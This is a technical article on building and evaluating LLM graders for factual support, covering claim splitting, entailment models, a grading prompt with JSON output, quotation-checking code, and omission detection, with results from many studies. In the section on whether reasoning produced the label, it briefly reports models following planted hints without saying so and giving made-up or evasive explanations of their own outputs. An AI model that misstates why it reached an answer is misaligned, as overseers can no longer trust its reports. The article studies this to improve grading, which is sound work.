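A claim has to make sense without the sentences around it. In *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024), a splitter turned a passage about the Sukhoi Su-57 fighter into claims such as "One factor is its performance in combat situations." A reader can't tell from this claim which aircraft it refers to or what the factor affects.

Some sentences in an answer are unclear. Metropolitansky and Larson's splitting method, Claimify, uses the question and nearby sentences to resolve ambiguous references, and sets a sentence aside if readers would probably disagree about its meaning. Depending on the language model, it set aside 2.4% to 5.4% of sentences, including some that were partly clear. A grader should report these sentences as ungraded so that readers know the score leaves out any errors in them.

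Splitting a sentence into claims can drop important qualifiers. Metropolitansky and Larson also discuss a sentence that calls a man named Miller the architect of Trump's immigration policies. If the splitter shortens this to "Miller has been described as an architect", a passage about a building architect with the same surname could support it. The splitting prompt in *The Warrant Gap* (2026) therefore requires every name, number, date, place and qualifier to appear in at least one of the resulting facts. One version of the method also checks each fact a second time alongside the full claim.

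If a claim includes all its qualifiers, one wrong date makes the whole claim an FP. In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) avoid this by storing a core statement and its qualifiers as separate units. For a sentence about France's population, the core is the figure of 64.5 million, and the qualifiers are the year 2026 and the exclusion of overseas departments. They tested the method on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, in which people had already labelled the facts. With the largest Qwen3.5 model they used, the score differed from the human one by 0.082 on average, compared with 0.092 when each claim passed or failed as a whole. Counting the units separately also brought the scores closer to the human ones with the other four models.

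The splitter can mistake an opinion for a factual claim. The sentence "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" contains two facts that a grader can check and one judgement that it can't. If the splitter passes on "The American flag is iconic", the grader will probably find no support for it and label it a false positive. Claimify removes such content before splitting.

The TriQua splitter can extract the same fact more than once. For example, from a sentence about the footballer Ronaldo winning two trophies at Corinthians, it can attach the club to each trophy. The score then counts the club twice, so a wrong club would add two false positives instead of one. With the largest Qwen3.5 model, removing duplicates reduced the average difference from the human scores from 0.085 to 0.082.

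Some claims need two passages to support them, such as the one about the *Parasite* director's year of birth. A grader that checks each passage separately will reject these claims, so it should compare every claim with all the passages together. The form of the claim can matter too. Liu and colleagues compared two earlier splitters on HoVer, a dataset of claims that depend on several linked facts, using the largest Qwen3.5 model. VeriScore, which writes claims as sentences, reached an F1 of 83.6%, while RefChecker, which writes each claim as a subject, a relation and an object, reached 77.7%. Liu and colleagues suggest that full sentences preserve more of the wording that links the facts.

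Two hand checks suggest that language models seldom make serious splitting errors. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers examined 410 claims from 15 answers. One claim misstated the answer, and 13 needed surrounding text to be understood. In *VetScore* (2026), which evaluates long answers to veterinary questions, the researchers found faults in 11 of 120 splits, most often a slight change of meaning. Correcting these faults by hand changed the affected scores by an average of 0.07. Averaged across all 120, the change was 0.006.

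These samples were small, so the splitter is still worth checking on new material. The first check is whether each claim follows from the answer, and the second is whether the claims together imply the whole answer. *DecMetrics* (2025) automates the second check by merging the claims and estimating the probability that they imply the original text. A low probability suggests that the splitter lost information.

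### How much splitting changes the results

Different splitters can produce very different numbers of claims from the same text. When Liu and colleagues split 200 long GPT-4 answers on subjects such as business, psychology and virology, RefChecker produced 5,198 claims and VeriScore produced 10,686. On the simpler biographies, the counts were much closer, at 3,253 and 3,567. The final scores for the biographies were also similar, and their correlations with human scores were 0.89 for RefChecker and 0.88 for VeriScore. A count such as "12 false positives" therefore means little unless the reader knows how the answer was split. Proportions may be more comparable, but the longer answers had no human scores to test this.

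Splitting doesn't necessarily make the grader more accurate. Liu and colleagues also tested short claims that came with their evidence. The grader either judged each claim whole or split it, checked the parts, and rejected the claim if any part failed. Judging the claim whole gave the best overall F1 with both Qwen3.5 models reported:

| Method | Qwen3.5-397B | Qwen3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| No splitting | 86.2% | 87.6% |
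| TriQua | 85.9% | 83.5% |
| VeriScore | 83.6% | 82.5% |
| RefChecker | 81.1% | 81.5% |

Splitting a claim into parts gives the grader more chances to reject a supported claim, because wrongly rejecting one part is enough. Liu and colleagues examined 50 errors that TriQua made with the smaller model and found that the main causes were this strictness and faulty or ambiguous labels in the test data.

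Results from 2024 were similar. *MiniCheck* (2024) introduced a small model trained to check claims against documents. In its tests, splitting barely changed GPT-4's accuracy but multiplied the cost by two to four. Hu and colleagues then found that on claims from Wikipedia, the most aggressive splitter raised the balanced accuracy of a weak checker, AlignScore, from 54.8% to 56.9%, but lowered that of the stronger MiniCheck from 80.0% to 71.1%. Splitting helped the weak checker by making each comparison easier, but the stronger one gained less from this and was still hurt by bad splits. Their system also searched again for each part, so some of the loss may have come from poor retrieval.

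The evidence given for each part also matters. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting claims into parts raised F1 by 0.0625 on one dataset when each part came with its own matching evidence. Giving every part the evidence for the whole claim instead made almost no difference on that dataset and did not help on two others. The grader therefore needs to find the right passages for each claim, even when it can see all the retrieved evidence.

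### Claim-by-claim grading or one overall verdict

Many graders give the whole answer one mark instead of labelling each claim. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches by adding errors to correct answers in stages. They took 100 questions that people had typed into Google, with long answers drawn mostly from Wikipedia. A language model paraphrased each answer to create level A0. The researchers then selected factual details that shared no words with the question, and had a model replace more of them with plausible errors at each level from A1 to A4.

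One answer describes US Independence Day. Level A1 changes the date of the Declaration of Independence from 4 July to 5 August 1776, A2 also changes the year to 1781, and by A4 the answer describes independence from Spain. Each of the 100 questions had five versions of its answer, 500 in total, and the researchers knew how each set of five should rank.

A good grader's score should fall as the level rises, so the ideal correlation is −1. Pearson correlation measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, and Kendall's tau measures whether they put the answers in the right order.

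| Method | Model | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mark from 1 to 5 | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.74 | −0.86 |
| One mark from 1 to 5 | Phi-4 14B | −0.74 | −0.81 |
| One mark from 1 to 5 | Mistral Small 3.1 24B | −0.71 | −0.76 |
| One mark from 1 to 5 | Gemma 3 4B | −0.63 | −0.79 |
| One mark from 1 to 5 | Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.63 | −0.72 |
| One mark from 1 to 5 | Prometheus 2 7B | −0.62 | −0.70 |
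| Claims labelled by a language model (Ragas) | GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| Claims labelled by an entailment model | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.83 | −0.94 |
| Claims labelled by an entailment model | Gemma 3 12B | −0.82 | −0.96 |

All three claim-based versions did better than every overall judge. Llama 3.3 70B is the only model in both groups, so its two results give the closest comparison. Splitting isn't the only difference between them, because in the claim-based version Llama only splits the text and a separate model labels the claims.

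The test also suits claim-based scores because its levels differ in how many facts are wrong, which those scores count. A mark from 1 to 5 is too coarse to reflect small changes. The graders are old, since the experiments are unchanged from a 2025 workshop paper, and Gharsallah and colleagues acknowledge that they have not thoroughly tested recent reasoning models.

Somewhat newer graders give a more mixed picture. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, asked models to call an answer supported, partially supported or unsupported, given a reference answer. The instructions told the model to split the answer, split the reference, split both, or apply an overall rubric without splitting anything. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with several correct answers, half of the test items were deliberately incomplete. The graders' accuracy was:

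| What the grader splits | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | 77.8% | 56.5% | 55.0% |
| Nothing (overall rubric) | 85.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% |
| Both texts | 90.0% | 80.3% | 75.5% |
| The reference | 97.5% | 93.3% | 86.8% |

Splitting only the answer did worst because a list of the answer's claims doesn't show what is missing. GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of the incomplete answers this way. Splitting both texts, as in the procedure above, beat the overall rubric but used 71% to 74% more tokens. On TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers contradict the reference, splitting only the answer was at least as accurate as the rubric for every grader, including Claude Sonnet 4.6.

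These rankings depend on how the labels treat omissions. Zhang built the incomplete items by keeping half of the accepted answers, and the complete ones by copying the reference exactly. Zhang then labelled 60 items by hand, and counted nine answers built to be incomplete as supported. With these labels, splitting the answer did slightly better than the rubric for all three graders, and splitting the reference came last.

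The advantage that Gharsallah and colleagues found therefore only partly carries over. When a strong grader only has to accept or reject an answer, an overall verdict can be as accurate as claim-by-claim grading and take less computation. Grading each claim is more useful when someone needs to know where the errors are or how much of the answer is wrong.

The individual labels still need checking. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), four versions of a system each flagged between 141 and 157 claims. An audit of the best version confirmed only 50.6% of its flags as real hallucinations, so counting every flag would have roughly doubled the number of hallucinations reported.

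### Using an entailment model as the grader

An entailment model takes two pieces of text and estimates whether the second follows from the first. It is often much smaller than a language model and doesn't write explanations, so it can label many claims with little compute. A language model usually still splits the answer into claims. HallDetect, the system in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026), works this way and compares each claim with source passages of several lengths.

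Kumar and colleagues tested whether an entailment model could replace a language model as the grader. They used DeBERTa's entailment results to build a graph linking the answer's claims to sentences in the source, then looked for patterns that indicated errors. On 390 RAGTruth answers, this method detected 92.7% of the marked errors, compared with 91.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also raised fewer false alarms per error-free answer (5.6, compared with 7.5). The graph method did better on text written from structured data, while Gemini did better on answers to questions.

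This result depended on the graph. The same entailment model found only 64% of the errors when it compared claims and source sentences in pairs. It also gave claims with marked errors a median support score of 0.986, barely below the 0.995 it gave error-free claims.

The approach failed on summaries that reworded their source. Across 200 pairs of correct and fabricated summaries from HaluEval, the graph flagged 96% of the fabricated ones and 92% of the correct ones. Its balanced accuracy was 0.522, close to chance. On LLM-AggreFact, it scored 0.621, compared with a published 0.750 for a version of MiniCheck, so training a small model for fact-checking may help.

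Gharsallah and colleagues' corrupted answers were easier for an entailment model to grade because they changed individual facts but stayed close to the reference's wording. Entailment models are therefore a reasonable choice when answers stay close to the wording of their sources. However, they can be easier to fool than prompted language models. Gharsallah and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding empty phrases such as "the document discusses" raised scores from MiniCheck and AlignScore but had less effect on graders based on prompted language models.

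## Writing the grading prompt: reasoning, quoted sources and output format

Once the claims are split and the evidence is numbered, the grader uses the prompt below to compare them and label the claims in the answer. Each sentence of the evidence has its own number, so 3.2 is the second sentence of passage 3. A program fills in the parts in braces. The grader replies in JSON, a text format with named fields that code can read.

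```
Check each claim below against the evidence.

Use only the evidence. Ignore anything else you know, even if you are
sure that a claim is true or false.

Give each claim one label:
- SUPPORTED: the evidence states the claim or clearly implies it.
- CONTRADICTED: the evidence and the claim cannot both be true.
- NOT_IN_EVIDENCE: the evidence neither establishes the claim nor rules it out.
- EVIDENCE_INSUFFICIENT: the text that should settle the claim is cut off or unreadable, or the passages disagree about it.

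Rules:
1. The claim may be worded differently from the passages, but it must mean
   the same thing. Every name, number, date, place and qualifier in the
   claim must match.
2. Read all the passages together, because checking a claim may take
   several sentences.
3. For every label except NOT_IN_EVIDENCE, give the number of each
   sentence you used and copy the deciding words exactly.
4. Explain your decision in one or two sentences before the label.
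5. Do not count the labels or calculate a score.

Return a JSON list with one record per claim, in the order given, and
no other text. Each record has these fields, in this order: "claim",
"sources" (a list of "sentence" and "quote" pairs, which may be empty),
"reasoning", "label".

EVIDENCE
{numbered evidence}

CLAIMS
{list of claims}
```

Two of the five claims about Marie Curie concerned her Nobel Prizes. Suppose the evidence contains these sentences:

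```
[2.1] The 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics went jointly to Henri Becquerel
      and to Pierre and Marie Curie.
[3.1] In 1911 Marie Curie received a second Nobel Prize, this time in
      chemistry.
```

The grader should then return:

```
[
  {
    "claim": "Curie won the physics prize in 1903",
    "sources": [{"sentence": "2.1",
                 "quote": "The 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics went jointly to Henri Becquerel and to Pierre and Marie Curie"}],
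    "reasoning": "The sentence names Marie Curie as a winner of the 1903 physics prize.",
    "label": "SUPPORTED"
  },
  {
    "claim": "Curie won the chemistry prize in 1921",
    "sources": [{"sentence": "3.1",
                 "quote": "In 1911 Marie Curie received a second Nobel Prize, this time in chemistry"}],
    "reasoning": "The sentence dates the chemistry prize to 1911, not 1921.",
    "label": "CONTRADICTED"
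  }
]
```

Code counts each claim marked SUPPORTED as a true positive (TP) and each claim marked CONTRADICTED or NOT_IN_EVIDENCE as a false positive (FP). It leaves claims marked EVIDENCE_INSUFFICIENT out of the scores and reports how many there were.

### Why the prompt has these parts

Without the ban on outside knowledge, a grader could accept the claim that Curie had two daughters because it learned this in training. In a related experiment in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026), models had to confirm a belief that a user had stated. They were more accurate when told not to fact-check the belief, whether it was true or false, which suggests that such instructions have some effect. A grader may still use outside knowledge despite the ban, so its compliance needs a separate test.

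The label definitions mainly prevent false alarms. Kumar and colleagues varied several parts of the grader's input on 166 RAGTruth answers. Defining what counts as an error removed an average of 3.59 false alarms per error-free answer, the largest reduction from any change, while the whole gain in errors found came from including the source. Including the question improved neither result, so the prompt leaves it out. A longer list of error types can do harm. On a test of whether answers follow instructions, a list of 25 types raised the share of errors the grader found by 7.7 percentage points but also raised its false-alarm rate by 19 points.

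CONTRADICTED and NOT_IN_EVIDENCE are separate labels because the claims they mark need to be handled differently. Sentence 3.1 is enough to correct the year of the chemistry prize, but the claim about the daughters needs another search before anyone deletes it.

The fourth label, EVIDENCE_INSUFFICIENT, has a narrow definition because graders overuse this kind of option. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the same passages for claims from three fact-checking datasets. Human annotators had decided that the evidence supported or refuted 215 of the claims, but each model labelled between 17 and 82 of these "not enough information". Larger models did not necessarily do better. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the fewest of these labels, 17, while the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model gave 28. The researchers did not check whether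 the passages were complete, so some of these labels may have been justified.

In a separate run with the 9-billion-parameter model, they did trace the evidence. The system returned "not enough information" for 34 claims that had a definite answer, and for 33 of those the model had been given all the annotated evidence. Some of these answers came from a strict reading. For example, the model did not count a passage describing *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as science fiction as refuting the claim that it is a horror film. The annotators had accepted this inference, but a film can be both. Under the definitions above, the claim would be NOT_IN_EVIDENCE. Anyone who wants the annotators' looser standard has to write it into the prompt.

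The same model left two claims unresolved because they used "started living" to mean "was born". The paraphrase rule in the prompt is for such cases. Ispas and colleagues likewise tell their grader that it need not find the exact wording. The second half of the rule stops the grader from accepting a different date or a missing qualifier as a paraphrase.

The prompt leaves counting and scoring to code, as Ispas and colleagues do. Some claims also depend on a calculation, such as a percentage calculated from two counts in the evidence. The model in the fact-checking study sometimes declined to do such calculations. For material with many figures, the record could have an extra field where the grader writes the calculation for code to run.

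### Reasoning before the label

Writing out reasoning before an answer is called chain-of-thought. Most language models write from left to right, and each word depends on the text before it. The reasoning therefore has to come before the label to influence it, rather than just justify it afterwards.

In *HALU-J*, an early system (Wang, Chern and colleagues, 2024), a 7-billion-parameter model learned to sort the evidence by relevance, analyse each piece and only then give a label. With several pieces of evidence, some of them misleading, it was 91% accurate, compared with 78% for the Mistral model shown as its untrained counterpart and 83% for GPT-4o. Training on the task could account for much of the gain, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

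*ThinknCheck* (2026) compares prompting a model to reason with training it to reason, using LLM-AggreFact, the collection of claims and documents on which Kumar and colleagues tested their graders. Prompting an untrained 1-billion-parameter model to reason lowered its balanced accuracy from 55.7% to 51.4%. Training it on labels alone gave 57.5%, and training it to write reasoning before the label gave 78.1%. Prompting a model this small to reason evidently doesn't replace training it to do so.

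Larger models trained to reason show smaller and less regular gains. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) tests two pairs of models on the 11 LLM-AggreFact datasets. Each pair has an ordinary model and one of the same origin that was trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. For Llama 3.3 70B, this training raised the average score from 76.2 to 80.6 and improved the score on ten datasets. For Qwen 2.5 32B, the average rose only from 81.4 to 82.6, and the score fell on six datasets, including a drop from 83.2 to 75.2 on one set of summaries.

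Reasoning should help most when matching the claim to the evidence requires an inference. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) gives the example of a claim that water boils at 100°C and a document that gives 212°F. A 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck, which labels claims without reasoning, rejected the claim, while a 1-billion-parameter model that reasons accepted it. Reasoning adds little when a claim nearly repeats a sentence in the evidence.

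The most detailed comparison on factual support is Apple's *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), which ran the same graders with and without reasoning on six datasets of questions, retrieved passages and answers. It tested ordinary models, models trained to reason, and models trained specifically to detect unsupported answers. For the models trained to reason, an empty reasoning section turned reasoning off. Accuracy was mostly higher with reasoning, but it fell from 58.0% to 55.4% for the smallest model, which has 1 billion parameters.

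However, graders generally caught more errors without reasoning when very few false alarms were allowed. To test this, the researchers used the probability that the model gave to its label as a score, and raised the threshold until the grader rejected at most 1% of the faithful answers. One 8-billion-parameter detector that used reasoning caught 82.9% of the unsupported answers at its normal threshold, but it also rejected 17.3% of the faithful ones. At the 1% limit, it caught only 35.4% of the unsupported answers.

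Chegini and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. As a grader reasons its way to a wrong label, the probability it assigns to that label rises. In a parallel test on harmful text, the estimated probability that one harmless input was unsafe rose from 9% to 99%. After that, no threshold can separate the mistake from the correct labels. Reasoning did help in some cases. On questions about Covid-19, the reasoning model QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of errors at the 1% limit with reasoning and 26.6% without. Averaging the scores from the two modes raised this to 79.2%, and averaging generally matched or beat the better mode.

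These results favour reasoning for a grader that returns only labels. If false alarms must be rare and the label probabilities are available, grading with reasoning, grading without it and the average of the two are all worth testing. The record above has no field for the grader's stated confidence because it was a poor replacement for the label probabilities. In the tests on harmful text, filtering by QwQ-32B's stated confidence caught 15.5% of unsafe items at the 1% limit with reasoning and 10.0% without. Filtering by label probability caught 16.8% with reasoning and 30.6% without.

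Graders that compare answers for general quality also tend to do better with reasoning. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports average scores of 84.45 with reasoning and 75.57 without it on a multilingual test. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), graders became less consistent when they had to give a verdict without an explanation. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) found that the benefit varied between tests and was smaller for larger models. Choosing the better of two answers is a different task from checking a claim against a passage, so these results are only indirect support.

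The order of the fields matters less than whether the model reasons at all. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) found little difference between having models write the justification before the verdict and after it. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scored 72.5% with the justification first and 69.7% with the verdict first. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (Elbakian and Carton, 2025) asked for quotations instead of reasoning. GPT-4 was slightly more accurate on four of five datasets when it gave the label first, and Gemini 1.5 showed no significant difference.

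A model trained to reason usually does most of its reasoning before it begins the record, so the "reasoning" field is a short summary and its position probably has little effect on the label. For other models, putting the field first adds no output if the explanation is needed anyway. Small differences in results between prompts are weak evidence on their own, because a grader may change its verdict when the prompt is only reworded.

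### Whether the reasoning produced the label

A convincing explanation doesn't prove that the model reached its label that way. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes faithful reasoning as a process in which information passes from the prompt to the written reasoning and from there to the answer. In unfaithful reasoning, information can go straight from the prompt to the answer, and the written reasoning only looks like the cause. One test is to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes too.

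Sometimes a model's label contradicts its own written reasoning. One claim in the fact-checking study was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The evidence directly contradicted this, and the model correctly reasoned that the claim was refuted, but it chose the label "supported". Pavlíček and colleagues found 27 cases, from eight of the ten models, in which the label contradicted every passage that the model had assessed with confidence. In 19 of them, the model's assessments agreed with the annotators' label, so the mistake was in the model's final label.

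*When Video Verifier Scores Mislead* (2026) measured how much a written explanation affects the answers of models that check statements about videos. On one type of item, a Qwen model was 61.75% accurate when asked only for an answer. When it was asked to explain itself first, its accuracy had already fallen to 48.00% before it wrote the explanation and ended at 43.12%, so most of the drop came from the request to explain. Under a similar prompt, InternVL's accuracy fell from 79.88% before the explanation to 61.25% after it, so the text did affect that model's answers. Checking videos is a different task from grading text, but measuring accuracy before and after the explanation would work for text claims too.

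Other research tests whether models mention what influenced them. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises earlier experiments that planted hints in the prompt and found that models often followed them without saying so. However, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, so leaving it out is weak evidence of unfaithfulness. Models trained to reason may also acknowledge hints more often. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which three such models were substantially more faithful than ordinary models, although it tested only one kind of hint.

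Asking the grader afterwards why it chose a label may not reveal the real reason either. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted a rationale into a model's reasoning that led it to omit an expected item from its answer. When asked about the omission, the model could give a made-up or evasive explanation. The reasoning field is therefore most useful as an argument that a reader can check against the quoted passage.

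### Checking the quotations

Code can confirm that a quotation exists. In this Python example, `evidence` links each sentence number to its text:

```
def clean(text):
    return " ".join(text.split()).casefold()

def quotes_exist(record, evidence):
    sources = record["sources"]
    if not sources:
        return record["label"] == "NOT_IN_EVIDENCE"
    return all(
        clean(s["quote"]) != ""
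        and clean(s["quote"]) in clean(evidence.get(s["sentence"], ""))
        for s in sources
    )
```

The function ignores spacing and capitalization, then looks for each quotation in the sentence that the grader cited. It rejects an invented quotation, a real quotation with the wrong sentence number, and a SUPPORTED or CONTRADICTED label without a source. Real documents may also need a step that makes quotation marks and dashes uniform.

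Elbakian and Carton used the same kind of text matching on five datasets. On three of them, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 failed to return a valid quotation for less than 5% of the items. On long scientific articles, Gemini failed for 25.0% and the Turbo version of GPT-4 for 40.3%. An item counted as a failure only if it had no valid quotation, so the check above would have rejected more items. Both models are old, but the result is a reason to test the check on documents as long as those it will be used on.

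Requiring citations can also improve the labels. When Kumar and colleagues numbered the source sentences and required a citation for each complaint, false alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, while the share of errors found fell by only 0.5 percentage points. They made both changes together, so the effect of each is unknown. False alarms probably fell because a grader has trouble finding a sentence to cite for an unfounded complaint.

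But more structure can also increase false alarms. When the same grader received the source as a text version of the entailment graph, it found 97.9% of the errors but raised 5.5 times as many false alarms as it did with the full source.

The quotation check has three important gaps:

- **A real quotation may not support the claim.** If the grader cites sentence 3.1 for the claim that Curie had two daughters, the code finds the words and accepts the record.
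- **A quotation can leave out words that change its meaning.** From "There is no evidence that Curie visited Lisbon", a grader could quote "Curie visited Lisbon". Showing reviewers the whole sentence makes this easy to spot.
- **NOT_IN_EVIDENCE has no quotation to check.** If the grader overlooks a supporting sentence, the record looks the same as one for an invented claim. A second search of the bundle, using the words of the claim, can find some of these mistakes.

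*LitSumm* (Green, Ribas and colleagues, 2025), a system for summarising research on RNA molecules that don't encode proteins, shows the first gap in practice. It used GPT-4 Turbo to write 4,618 summaries from sentences in published papers, with a reference for each statement. Code checked that there were enough references, that each cited paper was in the input, and that the references were correctly formatted and spread through the text. It found problems in 2.1% of the summaries, and revision fixed about three quarters of them.

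The model then checked its own summaries. It received each one as a list of statements, together with the original sentences, and had to mark each statement true or false, explain why and find the support. It found problems in 17.3% of the summaries. After one revision based on these findings, about half of the flagged summaries passed, raising the overall pass rate to 91.5%.

Four of the researchers also rated a sample of 50 summaries by hand. They report that 94% were good or excellent, but the professional curator among them rated nine as inadequate. Typical faults were references that did not match their sentences and facts wrongly combined from several papers. In one case the model expanded the abbreviation DFU to "diabetic foot ulcer", although the input mentioned neither diabetes nor ulcers. A reference can be real, well placed and on topic without establishing the statement, and Green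 and colleagues say that the self-check is poor at catching wrong inferences that have "indirect" support in the input.

### Supporting evidence and evidence the grader used

A quotation can support the label without being what led the grader to it. The grader may have learned the date of Curie's prize in training and then found a sentence to match. Elbakian and Carton separate the question of whether an explanation shows how the model reached its prediction from the question of whether a correct explanation is a sign of a correct prediction. Quotations that a model writes on request can't show how it reached its label, but a correct quotation may still be a sign that the label is correct.

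Their results support this second use, at least on some material. They used an F1 score to measure how much the model's quotations overlapped with passages that people had marked as evidence. On scientific claims, GPT-4's quotations scored 0.76 when its label was correct and 0.11 when it was wrong. The wrong labels mostly came with quotations that the annotators had not marked. On health questions, the scores were much closer, at 0.37 and 0.29. A weak quotation is therefore a good reason to review a label, but a label with a strong quotation can still be wrong.

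Deleting a sentence and grading the claim again tests whether the label depended on that sentence. If the label stays the same, the grader may have used another passage or its own knowledge. When Elbakian and Carton removed the human-marked evidence from scientific documents, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.3% with the full documents to 63.3%. This shows that the evidence mattered overall, but not which sentence decided any one label.

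### Correcting labels with code

Code can also compare the label with the rest of the record if the record includes a field stating whether each quotation supports or contradicts the claim. This would make the Labor Day error easy to detect, because the passage was marked as refuting the claim but the label was "supported".

It is less obvious what the code should do with a label that fails a rule. Pavlíček and colleagues had their program replace any such label with "not enough information". In the run with the 9-billion-parameter model, this changed 24 labels. Ten of them had been correct and 14 had been wrong. The new label was right in only five of those 14 cases.

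The most damaging rule was meant for claims about what someone said. Words such as "declared" triggered it, and the model then had to check who had said what. The rule rejected ten labels, seven of which were correct. Two of those seven were for claims that weren't about statements. In one, that 35% of revenue "goes to states", the program treated "states" as a verb of speaking. Another rule required at least one passage to support the label, and it failed when two passages each supported half of a claim.

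Across the ten models, the net effect of the rules ranged from a gain of four correct labels to a loss of 15. The worst result came from a model that often understated coverage of the claim in a field that one rule checked. A safer design is to send contradictory records back to the grader or to a person, and to test each rule on labelled examples before letting it change anything.

### JSON or free text

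Two output formats let code read the labels. The grader can write freely and end each entry with a fixed phrase, such as "VERDICT: TP", that the code searches for. Alternatively, the software running the model can force it to produce valid JSON by blocking any token that would break the required structure.

Ispas and colleagues compared these approaches on 396 answers that people had marked correct or incorrect. All the graders wrote their reasoning and verdicts in free text, and the researchers extracted the verdicts in three ways. A strict search accepted only the exact phrase, a looser search allowed other characters between "VERDICT" and the label, and a second call to the model sorted the results into forced JSON. The scores below show agreement with the human judgments as an F1 averaged over different pass marks, where 100 is perfect.

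| Grader | Strict search | Looser search | Forced JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 87.44 | 89.62 | 90.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.14 | 86.47 | 75.33 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 92.20 | 93.83 | 89.05 |
| Llama 3 70B | 86.42 | 92.72 | 77.21 |

Forced JSON helped one model and hurt the other three. The looser search beat the strict one every time, by more than six points with Llama 3 70B. A poor parser can therefore lower a good grader's measured score. Ispas and colleagues recommend searching the text where possible and using forced JSON as a last resort.

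That advice may not carry over to current models. The four graders are old, and three ran in a compressed form. Forced JSON also required a second call, which gave the model another chance to make mistakes, so the experiment is better evidence against an extra conversion step than against JSON itself. The prompt above avoids that step by asking for the record directly.

If the model must answer in a fixed format, the format needs a free-text field for reasoning before the label. An ordinary model has nowhere to reason if the format contains only the label. *Beyond Answer Voting* (2026) uses a suitable order for checking disputed reasoning steps: the model writes its own derivation, assesses both sides, and then gives its verdict.

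Valid JSON can still contain errors, so code should check that every claim has exactly one record, that the claim's wording hasn't changed and that the label is one of the four allowed. In the main experiment of Pavlíček and colleagues, the grader broke the required format in 98 of 4,688 tasks. Of the ten models, five completed every task, and the others failed on up to 22 of 293 claims. The program should retry a failed reply and report it separately if it fails again, because labelling the claim NOT_IN_EVIDENCE would count a formatting mistake as a false positive.

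## Finding what the answer left out

The false negative (FN) is the hardest label to assign. The grader can compare an unsupported claim with the evidence because the claim appears in the answer. An omitted fact doesn't appear there, so the grader has to come up with the fact before it can notice the omission.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, argue that this would be a problem even for a perfect judge. A reviewer that can always tell whether an item belongs on a list can find every wrong entry by checking each one. But it can't confirm that the list is complete, because it may never have thought of a missing item. It therefore needs another source of candidates, such as the evidence bundle a grader has.

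Omissions can also do more harm than false statements. In *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of clinical answers, all six models had higher average scores for harm from omissions (0.79 to 2.28) than for harm from what they said (at most 0.61). Claude Opus, which was also one of the models tested, assigned these scores, so they depend on how well it finds omissions.

### Missing lines in AbsenceBench

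*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested a very simple form of the problem. The researchers deleted about 10% of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes, gave 14 models the original and shortened versions, and asked which lines were missing. A short program could do this perfectly. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, had an average F1 of 71.2%, with 95.4% on number sequences but only 30.9% on code changes. GPT-4.1 averaged 49.3%.

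Finding added lines was much easier. The three models tested on this scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code changes. Fu and colleagues suspect that models miss deleted lines because the attention mechanism, which relates one piece of text to another, has no text to attend to in a gap. When they put a marker at each gap, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 66.9% to 83.3% and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2% to 62.1%. This fits their explanation, but markers would help whatever the cause, because they also show where to look. A grader can't use this fix because placing the markers requires knowing where the gaps are.

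All of these models date from spring 2025 or earlier, so their scores are out of date. There is indirect evidence that newer models would do better on such a simple task. Chen and colleagues asked models to pick out every word in a 15-word list that met a stated rule. GPT-5.1's F1 rose from 0.673 without reasoning to 0.976 with it, and Claude Opus 4.8's rose from 0.881 to 0.964. But as Fu and colleagues point out, even a perfect score on AbsenceBench would not show that a model can notice missing evidence or a missing step in an argument.

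### Omissions in medical notes

Fox and colleagues studied a harder, more realistic case, in which a grader compares the transcript of a medical consultation with a note written from it. The lead author, Sebastian Fox, works at Composo, which sells evaluation tools, and the authors designed one of the methods they recommend. They have released the benchmark, the prompts and the graders' judgements.

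The clinicians' original notes had too many errors to serve as a reference, so the researchers extracted a list of facts from each transcript and had a model repair the note to match the list. They then paired each repaired note with copies containing one known error each. In 298 of the 500 pairs, the copy has a fact removed, and in the other 202 it has something added or altered.

Removing a fact completely was difficult because 32% of the 1,791 facts that the researchers located in the notes appeared in more than one place. A panel of models rejected 55 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, mostly because the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally. The benchmark therefore also includes partial removals, which leave a fragment of the fact or a full restatement of it elsewhere in the note.

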